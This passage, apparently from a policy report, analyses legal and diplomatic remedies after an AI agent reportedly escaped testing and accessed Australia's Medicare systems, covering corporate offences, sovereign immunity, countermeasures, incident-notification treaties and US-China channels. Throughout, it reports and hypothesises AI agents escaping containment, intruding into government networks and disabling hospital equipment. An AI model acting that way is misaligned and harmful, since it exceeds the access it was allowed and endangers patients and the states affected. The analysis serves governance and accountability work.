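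By November, HeadTopics was reporting as fact that the agent had broken no current law, but it cited no court, lawyer or police officer. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when asked on 10 November whether OpenAI had avoided charges for that reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

The Australian Federal Police gave a narrower explanation in reply to a question from Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament. They had received no "formal report of crime", had not begun an investigation and saw no need for further action at that stage. This does not mean the police found the intrusion lawful. The victim, Services Australia, is a government agency and could have reported a crime itself, but in September it had declined to say whether it would.

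### The proposed "failure to prevent" offence

To get around the problem of intent, the Australian review suggested making it an offence for a company to develop a model that "engages in harmful conduct" and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The government is also considering criminal penalties for "egregious" breaches of AI regulations.

Australia already has a corporate offence of this type. Since September 2024 a company has been liable for failing to prevent the bribery of foreign officials, a rule similar to one in Britain's Bribery Act of 2010. Suppose a construction company's sales agent bribes a foreign minister to win the company a contract. The company is guilty even if no director knew, unless it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

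| Element | Foreign bribery offence | Suggested AI offence |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | A company whose employee, agent or other associate pays the bribe | The company responsible for developing the model |
| The underlying wrong | Bribery, which is itself a crime | "Harmful conduct" by a model, not yet defined |
| The company's knowledge | Not required | Undecided |
| Precautions | The company must prove adequate procedures | Reasonable steps; the government has not settled who must prove them |

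**The developer.** The suggested wording fits a laboratory that trains and runs its own agent. It fits less well when a testing firm runs the agent and leaves the connection open, because that firm did not develop the model. Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* points out that the government has not decided how to divide liability between companies.

**Harmful conduct.** The bribery offence depends on a crime committed by a person. An AI model cannot commit a crime, so Parliament would have to define the forbidden conduct. Limiting harm to injury or damage would exclude the Medicare intrusion, but including every unwanted connection could keep the police busy with trivial cases. Parliament could instead cover conduct that would be a crime if a person had done it intentionally. This would include unauthorised access to restricted data, and Parliament would not need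 to create a new list of prohibited acts.

**Reasonable steps.** A court would probably ask whether the developer had isolated its test machines, limited the agent's permissions and checked its logs. OpenAI had weak controls in June and was slow to notice the intrusion, which would give a prosecutor a serious case. If the burden of proof were the same as in the bribery offence, OpenAI would have to show that its precautions were good enough.

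Edison adds that the government has not defined how much a company must have known, or how negligent it must have been, to commit the offence. Requiring proof that executives knew about the intrusion would bring back the difficulty the offence is meant to remove, but if no fault were required, a careful laboratory would be punished for an accident. A test of whether the company took reasonable steps lies between these options and resembles negligence.

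The offence could not fairly apply to events in June 2026, because it did not yet exist. It would also be difficult to enforce against a company with no assets in Australia, because American courts do not generally collect foreign criminal fines.

A frontier developer has reason to take the threat of prosecution seriously, because it has a known address, customers, and executives who would rather not stand trial. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio doubts that prosecution would change much, since the threat of it has not prevented many cyber attacks so far. But most people who break into computers hope to stay anonymous, so they have less reason than a developer to take the threat seriously.

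### Suing the American government for lax supervision

Nobody can sue the United States for damages unless Congress has agreed. In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, Congress allowed claims for the negligence of federal employees where a private person would be liable under local law. But the Act's discretionary-function exception defeats many complaints about poor regulation. It protects decisions in which officials have a choice and that involve considerations of public policy, even if the officials choose badly.

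After a fire killed more than 120 people on a Boeing 707, claimants argued that federal aviation officials should have noticed that a lavatory waste bin did not meet fire safety rules. In 1984 the Supreme Court rejected the claims. The officials had decided to spot-check manufacturers' work instead of inspecting every part of every aircraft, and the law protected that decision about how to use limited staff. A federal AI office that read only a sample of laboratories' logs could expect the same protection.

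Officials have no such protection when a specific rule tells them what to do. In 1988 the Court allowed a suit by the family of a baby who had caught polio from a vaccine. The family said officials had licensed the vaccine without first obtaining test data that regulations required. If that was true, the officials had no choice to make, so the exception did not apply.

Legislators have an awkward incentive to permit officials to act rather than require them to, because a law requiring an official to halt a test after an agent escapes could expose the government to claims, while one permitting it probably would not. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, lets the Secretary of Commerce decide whether to suspend a model. Under the voluntary arrangements now in force, an injured person would have trouble finding any specific duty that officials had broken.

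Besides a broken duty, the victim must show that a private person would be liable in similar circumstances, for example someone who undertook to inspect a machine for others' safety and did it carelessly. She cannot rely on strict liability, which the Supreme Court ruled out in 1972 in a case about damage from a military aircraft's sonic boom. The government is also generally not liable under the Act for an independent contractor's negligence.

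A foreign victim would find it even harder to win, because the Act excludes "any claim arising in a foreign country". Humberto Álvarez Machaín, a Mexican doctor, sued after people working for American drug officials abducted him in Mexico. He argued that officials had planned the abduction in California. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that the exception covers every injury suffered abroad, wherever the wrongful act or omission took place. A patient in Sydney would therefore lose even if an official in Washington had ignored a direct order to stop the test.

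### State immunity in foreign courts

The patient could try suing the United States in Australia instead. Under the rule of state immunity, one country's courts do not generally hear claims against another country. Australia's Foreign States Immunities Act of 1985 allows claims for death, injury and damage to tangible property, but only if the foreign state's act or omission took place in Australia. A failure to supervise a Californian laboratory takes place in America, so this exception would not cover her claim. The exception for commercial transactions would not help her either, because supervising an industry is an exercise of government authority.

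American courts have protected foreign governments in a similar way, even when the harm came through a computer. An American living in Maryland sued Ethiopia, alleging that its government had infected his home computer with spyware and recorded his activities. In 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case. It held that the entire wrong had to occur in the United States, and on his account Ethiopia had planned and sent the attack from abroad. Courts in other countries do not have to follow that decision, but it shows how hard it may be to sue a government even for its own intrusion, and a claim that a government supervised someone else badly is harder still.

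### The European duty to protect life

Governments in Europe have less protection when they ignore a known danger to life. The applicant in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) had lost nine relatives in the methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip. The European Court of Human Rights found that the authorities knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate risk to people living nearby and had not taken the necessary measures. It also faulted the criminal proceedings, in which two mayors had received tiny suspended fines. A Turkish court had awarded the applicant compensation, but the authorities had not paid it.

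The Court said that the duty covers any activity, public or private, that may endanger life. A government needs rules on licensing, safety and supervision for dangerous activities. The judges leave it some choice about how to protect people, but they do not treat a policy decision as an automatic defence, whereas an American court may.

Suppose a French laboratory tells a regulator that its agent can shut down hospital equipment, the regulator does nothing, and the agent kills patients in Lyon. Their families could sue in France and, if the French courts gave them no adequate remedy, take France to the European Court of Human Rights. An intrusion that exposed only health statistics would not trigger the state's duty to protect life. A patient in Sydney injured by an American laboratory's agent could not bring a similar case against the United States, because it is not a party to the European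 Convention on Human Rights.

### Building to government specifications

A laboratory working for the American government may have a defence that other developers lack. In 1983 David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned after his aircraft crashed into the sea off Virginia. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards and water pressure held it shut. Five years later the Supreme Court accepted, by five votes to four, that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if

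1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications,
2. the equipment conformed to them, and
3. the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The Court wanted to protect the government's choice of design. If contractors had to pay for that choice, they would raise their prices, and the government would bear the cost indirectly.

AI agents fit this test poorly. A specification can fix which way a hatch opens, but a developer learns much of what an agent does only by running it. If the defence department asks for "an agent that finds weaknesses in networks" and leaves the training to the laboratory, it has not approved a precise design for the behaviour that later causes harm. The laboratory would have a better defence if officials had studied and approved the particular feature that failed, such as an open internet connection. It would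 lose the defence if it had hidden from officials that the agent had escaped before.

A contractor also loses its protection when it disobeys instructions. In 2016 the Supreme Court denied immunity to a company that sent recruiting texts for the Navy, because it had allegedly texted people who had not agreed to receive them, contrary to the Navy's instructions. An engineer who connected an agent to the internet after the department had told her to isolate it would likewise have little basis for claiming immunity.

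### The hospital network at home and abroad

Suppose the laboratory and the testing firm from the hospital example are in California, and the safety office that had a duty to halt unsafe tests is a federal agency. A patient suffers lasting injury because the network failure delays her operation. Whether she is in California or Sydney, she must prove that the hospital was careless before it has to compensate her.

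| Possible defendant | Patient in California | Patient in Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | Liable if it was careless, for example in leaving a known flaw unrepaired | The same |
| Testing firm | Good negligence claim, if the firm has money or insurance | Good claim, but harder to pursue across borders |
| Laboratory | Good negligence claim because of the earlier escape | Good claim, but the laboratory may dispute where she can sue |
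| United States | Possible claim, because the office had a specific duty to act | No claim in American courts; immunity in Australian ones |

The laboratory shares responsibility with the testing firm. It knew the same agent had escaped a month earlier, so reasonable care required it to warn the firm and make sure the machine was isolated. Its failure to do so is negligence, separate from the mistake by the firm's engineers. The hospital may also have been careless if it had no plan for working without its network. Usback notes that Australian hospitals remain responsible for their patients' care when they use AI, and an attack by somebody else's agent does not end that duty either.

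Dividing the blame can reduce what the California patient receives. Suppose she proves $1 million in medical costs and lost earnings and another $1 million for pain and suffering. A jury assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the testing firm, which is bankrupt, and 40 per cent to the laboratory. Under California's rules, she can recover all her financial losses from the laboratory, but only its 40 per cent share of the damages for pain and suffering. She receives $1.4 million instead of $2 million. She might recover some of the rest from the United States if she can also show that a private inspector would have been liable.

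The patient in Sydney can sue in California, where the laboratory is based, but the laboratory may argue that Australia is a more suitable place for the trial. American courts sometimes accept this argument from American companies. After a gas leak in 1984 killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, a federal court in New York sent the victims' claims against the American company Union Carbide to India, where it settled for $470 million in 1989. The patient has a better reason than the Bhopal victims had to keep her case in the United States, because the engineers and the logs are in California. If she wins in Australia instead, she may have to ask a California court to enforce the judgment, and a laboratory with no business in Australia will argue that the Australian court had no authority over it.

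The hospital group can also sue the testing firm and the laboratory for the cost of restoring the network. If it has compensated patients, it can ask both defendants to contribute to those payments.

Suppose the defence department had ordered the agent and approved the open connection in its specifications. In California, the laboratory could use the contractor defence and the department could rely on the discretionary-function exception, so the patient might recover nothing from either. The patient in Sydney still could not sue the department, but she might do better against the laboratory. The contractor defence protects American federal policy, and an Australian judge applying Australian law would have little reason to adopt it. A private company also does not automatically share its customer's immunity. In 2021 an American appeals court refused immunity to NSO Group, an Israeli spyware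 company that said it worked for foreign governments. The Sydney patient would still have to collect any damages she won. If the laboratory's assets were all in California, it would ask the courts there not to enforce a judgment reached without allowing its American defence.

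## What an affected state can do

A patient in Sydney cannot sue the United States in any court, but her government can deal with the US government directly. It can respond in ways that range from a telephone call to deliberately breaching its own treaty obligations, and harsher responses must meet stricter legal conditions.

| Response | Legal condition |
|---|---|
| Ask the company for information, repairs or money | None |
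| Ask the home state to investigate or intervene | None |
| Protest formally to the home state | None, though a protest is stronger if it names a broken obligation |
| Take unfriendly but lawful measures, such as limiting market access | The measure must break none of the affected state's own obligations |
| Claim reparation | The home state must have breached an obligation it owed the affected state |
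| Take countermeasures | The home state must have committed a breach, and the response must be proportionate and peaceful |
| Plead necessity | A grave and imminent peril must threaten an essential interest, with no other way to protect it |

### Requests, protests and unfriendly measures

An affected state can usually get help fastest by asking the company, which has the agent's logs and can switch the agent off. The company can refuse unless a national law requires it to answer. If it refuses, its home state can order it to cooperate, as far as that state's law allows. Under the voluntary norms for cyberspace that United Nations experts agreed in 2015, states should respond to appropriate requests for help when malicious acts hit another state's critical infrastructure. A home state might object that this norm doesn't cover an escaped agent, because the agent acts without malice.

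A formal protest is usually a diplomatic note. A state that stays silent for long enough may lose its claim because it appears to have accepted what happened, and a protest prevents this. The note is also written proof that the home state knew of the danger.

State B might respond with retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act such as expelling one of state A's diplomats or ending a voluntary research programme. Limiting market access is more complicated. Under a free trade agreement in force since 2005, Australia and the United States generally promise to treat each other's service companies no worse than their own. A ban on American models alone would invite a trade dispute, unless Australia could rely on the agreement's exception for essential security interests. Australia could more easily defend a rule that applies to every frontier developer. The law it plans for 2027 appears to be such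 a rule, and Parliament can pass it without accusing the United States of wrongdoing.

### Claiming reparation

An injured state begins a claim by notifying the home state, and can specify which conduct must stop and what form reparation should take. Reparation can mean restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation, or giving satisfaction, such as an apology. Over the Medicare intrusion, Australia would first have to prove that the United States failed in its supervision. It might then ask the United States to make OpenAI delete the copied files, to pay for the investigation and to acknowledge the failure.

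It also matters who was injured. Services Australia is an organ of the state, so the intrusion injured Australia directly. When a foreign government's wrong injures an individual patient, her own government can take up her claim, but she must normally try the foreign courts first. The International Law Commission's 2006 articles on diplomatic protection make an exception for victims who had no relevant connection with the foreign state when they were injured. A patient in Sydney who had never heard of the laboratory should qualify for this exception.

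Walton argues that a state can owe redress simply because serious harm crossed a border. B would then not have to prove a breach by showing that A was careless, but few states have accepted such liability outside spaceflight. B could not move straight to countermeasures on this basis, because causing harm would not itself be a breach. If A then refused to pay what it owed, that refusal could be a breach.

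### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take to make another state end or repair its own breach. Suppose A breached its duty to prevent the harm to B's hospitals and now refuses to inspect the laboratory. B has promised by treaty to let A's airlines land at its airports. It may suspend that promise until A carries out the inspection, within these limits from the Articles on State Responsibility:

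- B must first call on A to comply, announce its decision and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights.
- It must aim to make A comply and not to punish it, choose a reversible measure where possible, and stop when A complies.
- The measure must be proportionate to the injury, taking account of how serious the breach was and which rights it affected.
- B may not threaten or use force, violate fundamental human rights or interfere with A's diplomats and embassies.
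- If the breach has ended and a court that can bind both states has the case, B must suspend the measure.

Arbitrators applied the proportionality rule to an aviation dispute in 1978. France had refused to let Pan American switch to a smaller aircraft in London on flights to Paris, and the United States threatened to stop some Air France flights to Los Angeles. The arbitrators did not find the American response clearly disproportionate, because a principle was at stake as well as money. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected a much harsher response by Czechoslovakia, which had diverted most of the Danube into a canal on its own territory after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project. The breach did not justify depriving Hungary of its fair share of the water. Suspending an aviation treaty over a few copied tables of statistics would probably be disproportionate too.

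A state takes countermeasures at its own risk. If it is wrong about the other state's breach, it has broken its treaty without an excuse. If Australia took countermeasures against the United States, it would face this risk from the start, because the United States denies that a general duty of due diligence applies in cyberspace.

B might also want to break into the laboratory's servers to copy the logs. Britain did something similar in the *Corfu Channel* case. Three weeks after the explosions, its navy swept Albanian waters for mines without permission, partly to secure evidence. The Court unanimously held that this violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Albania was responsible for the explosions. States disagree about whether entering a computer from abroad violates sovereignty in the same way. If it does, B would have to justify the entry as a countermeasure, which it could not do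 if the operation amounted to a use of force, as wrecking a data centre might.

### Necessity

A state can plead necessity even when nobody else has broken the law. In March 1967 the Liberian-registered tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters. Britain bombed it to burn the oil before more reached the coast, and no state protested.

Suppose an AI agent on a rented server in state A is switching off ventilators across state B. A's officials do not answer the telephone, and B cannot disconnect the hospitals in time, so B's cyber agency enters the server and stops the agent. A plea of necessity could succeed if B had no other way to save the patients and did not seriously harm an equally important interest of A, for instance by shutting down A's ambulance service. It would fail if B had contributed substantially to the emergency, or if B were only protecting something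 minor, such as a statistics website. Even if the plea succeeded, B might still have to pay for the damage to the server.

### Why a good claim may find no court

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have consented. They may agree to submit a particular dispute, join a treaty that sends certain disputes to the Court, or accept its authority in advance by a general declaration. The United States made a general declaration in 1946. After the Court ruled in 1984 that it could hear Nicaragua's case over the contras, the Reagan administration withdrew the declaration in October 1985, effective the following April. Australia still has a declaration but cannot use it to bring a case against a state without one, such as the United States.

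China and Russia have no general declaration either. Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin issued a joint statement at their meeting in November 2026 that covered the jurisdiction of international courts, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Arbitration also needs consent, which the United States gave in the *Alabama* and *Trail Smelter* disputes, when it was claiming compensation.

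A state that wins a judgment may still struggle to enforce it. In 1986, Nicaragua took its judgment against the United States to the Security Council, and the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance. Albania did not settle Britain's *Corfu Channel* claim until the 1990s.

An affected state could instead ask the UN General Assembly to request an advisory opinion, as Vanuatu did in its campaign for the 2025 climate opinion. The request would need a majority vote but not American consent. The judges could say whether the duty to prevent harm covers AI agents, but they could not order the United States to pay anyone.

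### What Australia chose

Australia dealt mainly with OpenAI, began work on its own law and argued for international standards. No published account records Australia protesting or making a claim to the American government over the intrusion, or an American reply, though the two governments may have discussed it privately. FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026) reports that Albanese treated later news of AI agents entering American government websites as more evidence for global rules, and left it to OpenAI to explain the breaches. Trump used his own speech to the General Assembly to attack calls to slow AI. His remarks showed his view of Albanese's broader argument but did not answer a complaint about Medicare.

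Ministers have not explained why they did not complain publicly to Washington, so any explanation is an inference. The alliance was probably one reason, since Australia depends on the United States for defence and intelligence and plans to buy American nuclear-powered submarines. Trade may have been another. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies, and Australia had already annoyed some of those companies over copyright.

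Australia also relies on American technology, including cloud services for government agencies. The Straits Times reported that Marles's trip to California in September was partly about cooperation on the newest models. A public quarrel with Washington could have put that cooperation and American investment at risk.

Even a country without an American alliance might have made the same decision, because OpenAI had the logs and was cooperating, the known damage was small, and the legal case against the United States was weak. Still, a short diplomatic note asking Washington to require prompt warnings in future would have had few drawbacks, and Australia could have relied on it after a worse incident.

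### Two models for warning other states

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn neighbouring countries. Two days later, radiation on a worker's shoes set off an alarm at a Swedish nuclear plant. The Soviet government admitted the accident that evening. In September, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

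A member state must notify "forthwith" any countries that may be affected if an accident could send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for safety. The duty applies even if a private company runs the reactor. The state must describe the time, place and nature of the accident, its likely cause and how it may develop, and name a contact point. It may choose whether to report an accident with a nuclear weapon.

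The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which governments revised in 2005 after the SARS outbreak, deal with dangers that are harder to recognise. Officials ask four questions about an unusual outbreak:

1. Is its effect on public health serious?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

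If two answers are yes, the state must notify the organisation within 24 hours of assessing the event. The organisation can also ask a government to verify reports from other sources, such as newspapers, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours.

An AI version of the health questions might have covered the Medicare intrusion despite the small damage. The intrusion was unexpected, and similar agents could enter systems in other countries. A treaty would have to settle several other matters:

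- **The event that triggers a warning.** Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, suggests an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutdown. Triolo's trigger would include the Medicare intrusion, and Chan's would not.
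- **The deadlines.** If a company had 72 hours to tell its government, the government had 48 hours to assess the report and then 24 hours to warn the victim, Australia would have heard by 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI's email.
- **The recipient.** Triolo suggests that dedicated technical staff handle the warnings, perhaps in an existing AI security institute or a new regulator.
- **The content.** The victim needs to know how the agent got in, which passwords it took, whether copies are still running and how to stop them.
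- **Secret projects.** An exception for military agents, like the one for nuclear weapons, would leave out some of the most dangerous systems.

Triolo adds that governments would first have to require their own companies to report, since they cannot pass on information they do not have. The United States has no federal law requiring such reports.

Governments may also fear the consequences of reporting an incident. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. If a home state reported every escaped agent, its companies might similarly lose foreign customers. Members could promise not to restrict a company merely because its government had sent a warning, while remaining free to act on the information in the warning.

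### The American and Chinese channel

The United States and China, the two governments with the most at stake, have started on a smaller arrangement. They agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). They held the first dialogue in September as part of trade talks in the United States, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

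After Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" and Beijing as saying "in November". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and warning each other directly of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

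The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. They did not put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

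It is less clear whether the promised exchange between officials took place. United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. By early December, neither government was known to have announced that the exchange had happened or what it had achieved. Neither had published rules for using the incident channel.

Mutual suspicion may limit what the two governments share through the channel. Former American officials told Chow that Washington could learn about China's progress and weaknesses from the talks, which gives Beijing a good reason to say little. Triolo thinks the channel could survive a crisis if the two sides protect sensitive information. Australia is not part of the arrangement, so if an American AI agent entered an Australian hospital's computer systems, neither government would have to use the channel to warn Canberra.

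### The United Nations

A wider system would probably need the United Nations. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the Security Council on AI's risks on 23 September, the Associated Press reported. The Council can impose binding duties on every member state, but the United States and China can each veto them.

The General Assembly has created two bodies without such powers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts, is to assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives all governments a place to discuss policy. Both deal only with non-military AI. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, thinks the United Nations could at least broker agreements on particular cross-border problems and at best spread enforceable rules. He also complains that existing frameworks are too narrow, leave countries out or cannot be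 enforced.

China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance, alongside its talks with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). But Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The scientific panel's findings might still help a country like Australia prove that a home state should have foreseen an escape.

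### A system still under construction

The hardest case arises before any harm has occurred. Suppose state B's intelligence service reports that a laboratory in state A is training an AI agent that could take control of foreign power grids. Nobody outside A has seen the agent, and A's government says the work is safe.

Under the Articles on Prevention, B can send A a documented explanation of its fears and request notice of the risk. If A sees no such risk, it must give its reasons, and if these do not satisfy B, the two must consult. During the consultations, B may ask A to reduce the danger and, where appropriate, suspend the work for a reasonable time. A may withhold military and industrial secrets but must share what it can in good faith. If they cannot agree within six months on how to settle the dispute, either may call for an impartial fact-finding commission. The Articles do not bind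 A, but B could reasonably model its request on this procedure.

B could attach warnings from the industry. According to VOA, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that he found it "hard to imagine" humans controlling machines a thousand times more capable than themselves. Such a statement gives A's officials reason to investigate, though it does not prove that this laboratory's agent is dangerous.

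An affected state has no veto over the training of an AI system in another state. In the *Lake Lanoux* arbitration of 1957, Spain objected to a French hydroelectric project that would divert water from a shared river system. The tribunal required France to consult Spain in good faith and consider its interests, but not to obtain its consent. The state where the laboratory operates can therefore consult the affected state, adopt reasonable safeguards and let the training continue.

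If A refuses even to assess a serious risk, it may already be in breach, and B could consider countermeasures before anyone is hurt. Necessity is a much weaker basis for action. In the Danube case, the Court accepted that a distant danger could be imminent if it was certain and inevitable, but it found Hungary's environmental fears too uncertain. Experts disagree about what future AI systems will do, so B's plea would probably fail for the same reason.

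In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state facing a rival's bid for AI dominance would probably sabotage the project, first by covert or cyber means and, if those failed, perhaps by attacking data centres. They think the threat of sabotage could deter reckless projects. However, a physical attack on a data centre would ordinarily violate the ban on force. A state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack or, on a broader view, an imminent one, and training a model does not count as either.

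In 1981, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, fearing that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later found that the attack led Iraq to begin a larger, secret weapons programme. An attack on one AI laboratory could likewise persuade A to move the work to a classified site, where B would learn even less about it.

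B may also mistake an accident for the first stage of an attack. If an AI agent escapes from a private laboratory in A and enters B's air-defence network, B may think A's army sent it, particularly if the laboratory has military contracts. B might then disable A's data centres. Officials in A who didn't know about the escaped agent would see an unprovoked attack and might retaliate.

Official investigations can also misattribute an attack. Some security experts disputed the American finding that North Korea was behind the Sony attack. Walton notes that part of North Korea's internet appears to have gone offline soon afterwards, though nobody established who was responsible. She also warns that counterattacks are hard to control.

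A warning prevents this only if the right people receive it. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. It had told Russia in advance, but the message did not reach the radar crews, who mistook the rocket for a possible American missile. President Boris Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase activated before the military concluded that the rocket was no threat.

Direct military contacts may reduce this danger between the United States and China. The Korea Times reports that their defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington in early November, and that a memorandum on preventing accidents was progressing slowly. Even after a direct call, B may still distrust A's explanation, because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. B would have better reason to believe A if A handed over the agent's logs at once and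 let B's engineers watch the laboratory switch the agent off.
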